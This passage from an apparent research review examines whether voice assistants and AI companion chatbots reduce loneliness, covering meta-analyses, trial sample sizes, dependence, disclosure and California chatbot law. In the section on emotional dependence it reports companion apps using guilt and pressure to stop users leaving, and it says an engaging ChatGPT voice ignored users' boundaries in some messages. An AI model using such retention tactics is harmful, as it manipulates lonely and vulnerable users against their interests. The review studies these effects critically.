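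Some reviews just count favourable studies. *Voice assistants' influence on loneliness in older adults* (2024) reported positive results in 11 of 13 studies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, found significant falls in loneliness in six of nine studies, mostly of robots. Such counts give a study of 15 people as much weight as one of 150, and they treat a fall without a comparison group as a success. The reviews also include some of the same studies, so their favourable findings are not independent.

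### Why three trials gave such a wide interval

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled only randomised trials. Three measured loneliness, with 95 people in the device groups and 95 in the comparison groups. The average effect was g = −0.67, which would be a substantial benefit, but the 95% interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23. With a standard deviation of 11 points on the UCLA scale, that interval runs from a 28-point fall in loneliness to a 14-point rise.

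The trials disagreed far more than chance would explain, which is called heterogeneity. Reviewers measure it by adding up the squared distances of the trials' results from their average, giving more weight to precise trials. The total is called Q. If chance were the only reason for the differences, Q would on average be one less than the number of trials, k. I² is the share of Q above that:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

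I² was 89% for Gou and colleagues' three trials, which implies a Q of about 18. Q would be about 2 if the trials' results differed only by chance.

With so few trials, reviewers have little information about how much results usually vary from one trial to the next. Gou and colleagues used the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which widens the interval to allow for this. Suppose, for illustration, that three trials of similar precision find effects of −1.5, −0.5 and 0:

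1. Their average is −0.67.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.76, so the standard error of the average is 0.76 / √3 ≈ 0.44.
3. For a large number of trials, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on each side. For three trials, the multiplier is 4.30.
4. The interval is therefore −0.67 ± 4.30 × 0.44, or about −2.57 to 1.23.

These invented results reproduce the published interval. If ten trials had the same average and spread, the interval would be about −1.21 to −0.12, which excludes zero.

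Gou and colleagues also removed one trial at a time, and the result stayed non-significant. They take this as a sign that no single trial was responsible for their conclusion, but the check was very unlikely to show anything else. With two trials left, the multiplier is 12.7, so two results averaging −0.67 would have to be within about 0.1 of each other for the pooled result to be significant.

A more basic problem is that none of the three trials compared a voice assistant with no voice assistant, so the average of −0.67 does not estimate what a smart speaker does for loneliness. In Shade and colleagues' trial, both groups had Alexa, so the trial would have contributed an effect of about zero even if the standard and enhanced routines had both made people much less lonely. The second trial tested Paro, a robotic seal, in weekly group sessions for people with mild dementia. The third tested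 a humanoid robot with care home residents for two weeks. The finding of no significant effect therefore leaves open whether voice assistants reduce loneliness.

A broader meta-analysis, *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026), pooled seven randomised trials with 580 people of all ages. It covered any intervention that relied mainly on digital or communication technology. The average effect was −0.21, with a narrower 95% interval of −0.59 to 0.17.

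Meier also calculated a prediction interval, the range where the true effect of the next programme is likely to fall, and it ran from −1.14 to 0.63. This interval is more relevant to a care provider choosing one device than the confidence interval, which concerns the average effect across all such programmes. It includes both a large benefit and a moderate increase in loneliness.

### How many people a trial needs

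The Tokyo trial's effect of 0.27 and the pooled improvement of 0.27 for devices without a robot body both suggest planning for an effect of about 0.3. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the expected difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real and of the expected size, four trials out of five will detect it. For an effect of 0.3:

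2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175 per group, or 350 people in total

Halving the expected effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs, so a trial planned around too large an effect will recruit too few. Murayama and Takase expected a difference of 7 points with a standard deviation of 10, based on an earlier trial of Paro. The formula then gives 32 people per group, and they aimed for 36 to allow for dropout. They found a difference less than half as large as they had expected.

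Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's starting score. This multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the total falls from 350 to about 178. If a quarter of participants drop out, as in the Kansas study of homebound people, they need to recruit about 240.

The next table applies the same formula to the trials that measured loneliness. It gives the smallest effect each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the same correlation of 0.7 and no dropout.

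| Trial | Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 2024 | Echo Show or Echo Dot | 16, 18 | 0.69 |
| Shade and colleagues | Enhanced or standard routine | 26, 24 | 0.57 |
| Murayama and Takase | Robot or nothing | 34, 34 | 0.48 |
| Landucci and colleagues | Smart display or laptop | 86, 91 | 0.30 |
| Landucci and colleagues | Either device or neither | 177, 91 | 0.26 |

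Only the Wisconsin trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3. The Tokyo trial was more sensitive than its row indicates because its participants' scores were unusually stable, with correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 in the two groups. The two Alexa trials compared versions of the same product. Differences between versions are likely to be smaller than the difference between having Alexa and not having it, so these trials would have needed more people. Shade and colleagues planned for 59 participants and an effect size of 0.35. If that effect size means a difference between two groups in standard deviations, the basic formula requires about 256 participants.

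Small trials also distort the published record. With 17 people per group and no adjustment for starting scores, a difference must reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the expected direction will be more than double the true effect, and trials with estimates closer to 0.3 will seem to have found nothing. Meier found a possible sign of this distortion, since the seven trials' results varied with their size more than chance would explain. However, a second check did not suggest that any trials were missing.

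Recruiting enough people is difficult but possible. Psychiatric News, in *Brief lay delivered phone interventions can reduce loneliness among older adults*, reports on a Hong Kong trial that randomly assigned 1,151 people to mindfulness training, encouragement to take up meaningful activities, or friendly, supportive calls. Trained lay counsellors delivered all three in eight phone sessions. A year later, loneliness had fallen significantly more in the first two groups than in the group that received only friendly calls. A voice assistant trial could similarly compare an assistant that chats with one that prompts people to ring a friend or go out.

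## Possible harms and what conversational AI trials add

In the trials, researchers mainly tested whether a device makes people less lonely, but it could also leave them worse off. They might see less of other people, come to depend on the assistant emotionally, become upset when somebody takes it away or changes it, or tell it things they later regret sharing. Researchers studying smart speakers have examined these harms mostly in passing, so much of the evidence comes from chatbot studies.

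### Less contact with people

Loneliness can prompt someone to call a friend, but if talking to Alexa eases the loneliness, they may not call. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews research on AI companions, which are chatbots built for lasting relationships. The review gives two common explanations of how they could displace people. They may satisfy the need for company, or they may appeal to users who want to avoid the unpredictability of other people. The review cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation.

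On the other hand, a speaker can add to human contact, as it did for the older people in Michigan and Germany who used theirs to make calls. For people with few visitors, time with the speaker may also replace silence rather than time with friends.

Long-term smart-speaker studies have mostly relied on participants' impressions to judge this. The Tokyo team did count contacts with friends and relatives and found no clear change, but it tested a robot with human operators.

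In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran a fairer test by randomly assigning people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. According to De Freitas, the two groups, 183 participants in all, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with people. This counts against a large effect in either direction over three weeks, though chatbot use could take longer to displace human relationships.

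A longer study's results depended on the measure. In *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year, as 404 Media reports. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but using them did not significantly predict a loss of connection, which fits substitution. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, which fits dependence. Folk and Dunn describe the connection measure as broader and more stable, and they urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

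### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence usually means feeling that one needs the assistant and being distressed without it, so relying on Alexa for alarms does not count. Among the smart-speaker studies, the survey that followed parents for two and a half years came closest to measuring emotional dependence. Parents who associated the assistant's absence with sadness used it more, but this association could reflect either mild fondness or a problem.

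The concern is that companies can profit from users' dependence. De Freitas describes an audit that found five AI companion apps using guilt or pressure when users tried to say goodbye, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas suggests that they work by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible because they have fewer others to care for.

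The audit covered companion apps, not smart speakers. A command-based assistant stops when told to and can sound hurt only if a developer has scripted it to. Generative voice assistants could behave more like the apps, so somebody should audit what they say when a user ends a conversation.

Attachment can also help people. A child who feels safe with a parent explores more, and an assistant might similarly give its owner the confidence to deal with other people. De Freitas cites a six-week trial, co-authored by De Freitas, in which students given a wellbeing chatbot felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students given nothing. The review describes the evidence for this kind of benefit as tentative. The three-week trial also gives little sign that AI companions are unusually addictive, since the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after it ended.

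### Taking the speaker away, or changing it

Researchers who lend people a speaker may cause distress when they take it back. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (Mahmood and Huang, 2024) describes a Johns Hopkins University study in which 15 older adults had Alexa at home for four weeks. For the last two weeks, the team added a skill that let participants hold longer conversations with ChatGPT.

Participants thanked Alexa, greeted it and laughed at its replies. The logs include both "I love you" and "You're a circular idiot." One woman, who had nobody to say good morning to, found the speaker intrusive at first, but by the end she was greeting Alexa every day and thinking of it as "Hey girl".

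At the end, participants could keep the speaker or take its market price in cash. All but three kept it. That is weak evidence of attachment, because someone who wanted it only as a kitchen timer might have made the same choice. The study also could not show how people react to losing a speaker, because most participants kept theirs and the three who gave it up were probably among the least attached.

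Mahmood and Huang nevertheless warn that removing an assistant may distress people who have grown fond of it. They advise researchers to use devices cheap enough to leave behind. Where that is impossible, they suggest pointing participants to affordable alternatives, extending their access, holding a closing session to help them adjust, and staying in touch. Leaving the device behind is sensible even without proof of distress, since an Echo Dot costs little compared with the researchers' time. Studies that must take devices back should at least ask people how they feel a few weeks later. The published Würzburg analysis covers only the period before the students returned their devices.

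A company can also take away a familiar assistant by changing its software, even if the speaker stays. When the company behind Replika, an AI companion, removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and more of them described the companion as lost. OpenAI's change to GPT-5 also drew complaints, but with weaker signs of loss, according to De Freitas. In both cases, signs of poor mental health and calls to bring back the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as somebody they were attached to. People who post after an update are likely to have stronger feelings than those who don't, so these posts cannot show how common such distress is.

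The same researchers asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Users expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite voice assistant, app or car, but less than a pet. This suggests that losing a voice assistant would usually be easier, but these users had chosen Replika for companionship. Jack, the 92-year-old widower who said that losing his speaker would be like losing somebody in his flat, might have answered differently.

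The move from Alexa to Alexa+ is a similar change to a familiar assistant. The speaker and the name stay the same, but the assistant talks differently. Some owners may find it better company, while others may miss the predictable replies. Google is due to retire Google Assistant on home devices in August 2027, so researchers could measure attachment and loneliness in the same homes before and after. Losing the assistant can also reduce human contact if its owner can no longer make calls by voice, which is a practical reason to help older owners through the change.

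### Telling a speaker private things

Of the possible harms, long-term research on voice assistants has measured disclosure most directly. In the two-month survey of 354 users, people who told the assistant more about themselves became more worried about privacy but did not tell it less afterwards. The survey did not establish whether anyone suffered as a result.

The Johns Hopkins study shows how readily people disclose things at home. The team gave 12 older adults a script of symptoms to discuss with a voice assistant connected to ChatGPT. Only two kept to it. Four began with the script and moved on to their own concerns, and six asked about their own health from the start, including leg cramps, poor sleep and how their medicines interacted. All 20 younger adults who did a similar task in a laboratory followed the script. Mahmood and Huang think people felt safer at home, although the groups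 also differed in age and probably in how many ailments they had.

People who live alone may have nobody else to ask late at night, and they may forget that a company is storing the conversation. Other people in the home may overhear it or find it in the account's history.

But an assistant often needs private information to be useful, including when it helps people get out of the house. The woman who greeted Alexa every morning bought two more speakers after the study. They can remind her when to take her medicines and when to leave for meetings only because she has shared her calendar. If she had shared less, she might have had less contact with people. A reasonable compromise is to let owners share a calendar without the company keeping recordings of everything they say.

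### Four weeks of ChatGPT, by text and by voice

A larger trial measured three of these concerns: contact with people, emotional dependence and disclosure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 American adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The participants' average age was 40, and most had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

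The team randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- text
- a neutral voice, with a professional manner
- an engaging voice, with more expressive speech and warmer replies

It also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some could talk about anything, some received a personal topic every day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Three versions and three kinds of conversation made nine groups.

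The team measured loneliness (using eight UCLA items), how much people socialised, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in other parts of life. The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, and how each outcome changed with more daily use. All figures are adjusted for people's starting scores, and the voice comparisons are also adjusted for time spent.

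| Outcome | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | – | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All of these results are statistically significant except the one with a p-value beside it. The dash means that the main results give no figure for that comparison.

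Voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the differences were tiny. The loneliness gap was 0.04 points, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of starting scores (0.77). This is equivalent to one person in three changing one of their eight answers by a single step.

Even this small advantage may come from the way the team adjusted for time. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 minutes for text. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, the extra time is part of what the voice does, and adjusting for it removes that part. The unadjusted difference can be estimated from the table:

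unadjusted difference ≈ adjusted difference + coefficient for daily use × difference in daily use

If the coefficient for daily use is per minute, which would match the units on the paper's graphs, the sum for loneliness with the engaging voice is:

−0.03 + 0.03 × (6.16 − 4.35) ≈ +0.02

The same sum gives about +0.07 for emotional dependence. By this estimate, people assigned the engaging voice ended up no less lonely than people assigned text, and perhaps slightly more dependent, though the figures are too heavily rounded to prove that. Still, the total effect, including any extra time spent talking, matters to someone choosing between a speaker and a text chatbot.

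Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Why the link with heavy use is not causal

In a randomised trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the trial randomly assigned only the version and the kind of conversation, so it isn't randomised evidence that longer use causes harm. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes.

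Suppose one participant's partner moves out in the second week. Her evenings are now empty, so she talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes instead of five, and by the fourth week she is lonelier than when she started. The analysis accounts for how lonely she was on the first day but not for the separation, so her record looks the same as that of someone the chatbot made lonelier.

Heavy use could still be harmful. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot for 5 or 20 minutes a day, or by having the chatbot end conversations earlier for half of the participants. Until they do, long daily use is a reasonable sign that someone may be lonely, which could be useful for a relative or care worker to know, but reducing that use might not help.

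Use also seems unlikely to have taken much time away from friends for most participants, since it averaged just over five minutes a day. If such short use reduces socialising, it probably does so by making people less inclined to seek company.

In the trial's exploratory results, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less with people and were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues list no significant link between seeing it as a friend and loneliness, whereas the Würzburg study found one. They asked about friendship only at the end, so people might have come to see ChatGPT as a friend because they were already seeing less of others. Older participants also tended to be more dependent on the chatbot. This matters for smart speakers, although few participants can have been as old as those in the speaker studies.

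Participants whose assigned voice sounded like the opposite gender ended up lonelier (0.17) and more dependent (0.16) than the others. Both gaps are larger than those between voice and text, and the loneliness gap is at least four times as large. The team assigned the voices randomly, so a causal effect is more plausible than it is for time spent. But this was one of many comparisons and could be a false positive, so it deserves a follow-up.

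OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, so its behaviour may not match that of current assistants. The text and voice versions also differed in behaviour as well as sound. By an automated count, the text version suggested social activities in about 15% of its messages, and the voice versions did so less often. The engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, perhaps because it sometimes cut people off. A company could change either behaviour in an update, so these results cannot be treated as fixed properties of voice.

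### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot with both a person and a non-social task in a study published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the study. The team randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some texted a chatbot called Sam that was designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

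Only the students who texted a person became less lonely on the UCLA scale. Those who texted Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept the journal. In the moment, though, chatting with Sam left students in a less negative mood than writing their sentence did.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic words cannot explain the result. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another, more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite someone to a party. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

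The comparison was not entirely even. The human partners met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have helped them trust each other. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, students had to start again with it every day.

The study could also have missed a small benefit from Sam. With about 99 students in each group and a correlation of 0.7 between first and last scores, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely. Most students were not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

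These findings are compatible with *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a study De Freitas co-authored, if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but changes it little over two weeks. Participants in that study talked to a chatbot each day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Their ratings fell by an average of 7.6 points within a session, from a starting level of 36.6. De Freitas notes that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week among people who did not use the chatbot, possibly because the researchers' daily questions felt like a form of care.

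### From texting to a speaker in the home

The student study tested only conversation. Sam did not play music, read the news or call relatives, which many smart-speaker owners value. Sam was also much better at conversation than a command-based assistant. If two weeks of warm, open-ended chat left students as lonely as before, any lasting benefit from an older Alexa probably came from something other than its conversation.

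In the ChatGPT trial, text users disclosed more about themselves and had more emotional conversations than voice users. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because typing is more discreet. Talking to a smart speaker in a shared kitchen is even less private, so its owner may be less likely to confide in it. Someone who lives alone has less reason to hold back, as the health questions at Johns Hopkins suggest.

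The most important difference is probably what other company is available. A new student is surrounded by people of the same age who also want friends, while a homebound woman of 85 may speak to nobody all day. Dunn says that AI companions might therefore be more valuable to isolated older people. This is a plausible hypothesis, but it does not make the chatbot better than a person. If a charity can arrange a daily message or call from someone, the student study is a reason to try that first. A trial for older people should include a group that gets this daily contact, a group with a generative speaker, and a group with neither.

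### Would a smart speaker count as a companion chatbot?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, and most of it took effect in January 2026. The law covers AI systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by having human traits and keeping up a relationship over time. It exempts a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant only if the device "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and does not produce outputs likely to cause an emotional response.

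| Condition for exemption | Original Alexa | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| Is a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant | Yes | Yes, when used on a speaker |
| Does not sustain a relationship | Probably met | Doubtful, because it stores personal facts and uses them later |
| Is unlikely to cause emotional responses | Probably met, though it tells jokes | Doubtful, because it can sound excited or empathetic |

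The law's exemption, read plainly, would probably not cover a generative assistant with memory. Memory alone does not settle the matter, since remembering a nut allergy does not necessarily amount to a relationship with the owner. But an assistant that remembers the owner's family, has a chosen personality and sounds sympathetic comes close to what the law describes. A device without the exemption falls under the law only if it can also meet social needs. Amazon has compared a conversation with Alexa+ to one with an insightful friend, which would make it harder for the company to deny that Alexa+ can meet them.

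Law firms summarise the exemption differently. Bass, Berry & Sims states that the law does not cover stand-alone devices that process voice commands. ZwillGen includes the exemption's conditions and concludes that the law seems to cover any system able to serve social or emotional needs. ZwillGen's reading is closer to the text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that words such as "sustained" leave room for subjective judgement, especially with general-purpose assistants.

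For adults, being covered has modest consequences. The company must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and it must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. Few speaker owners would mistake the device for a person, even if they call it a friend.

Much more is at stake for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed a second law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, so the same uncertainty about speakers applies. From July 2027, companies that let children use such chatbots must by default limit each child to an hour per session and two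 hours a day. They must also switch off memory of past conversations by default, with some allowance for those aged 16 and over, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support.

These rules would be awkward to apply to a speaker in a family kitchen, where a five-year-old and a parent may use the same device within a minute of each other. They would also cover children, the group in which researchers found the clearest lasting attachments. The 2025 law gives adults who live alone no comparable protection, and it does not require companies to warn them before changing or withdrawing an assistant.
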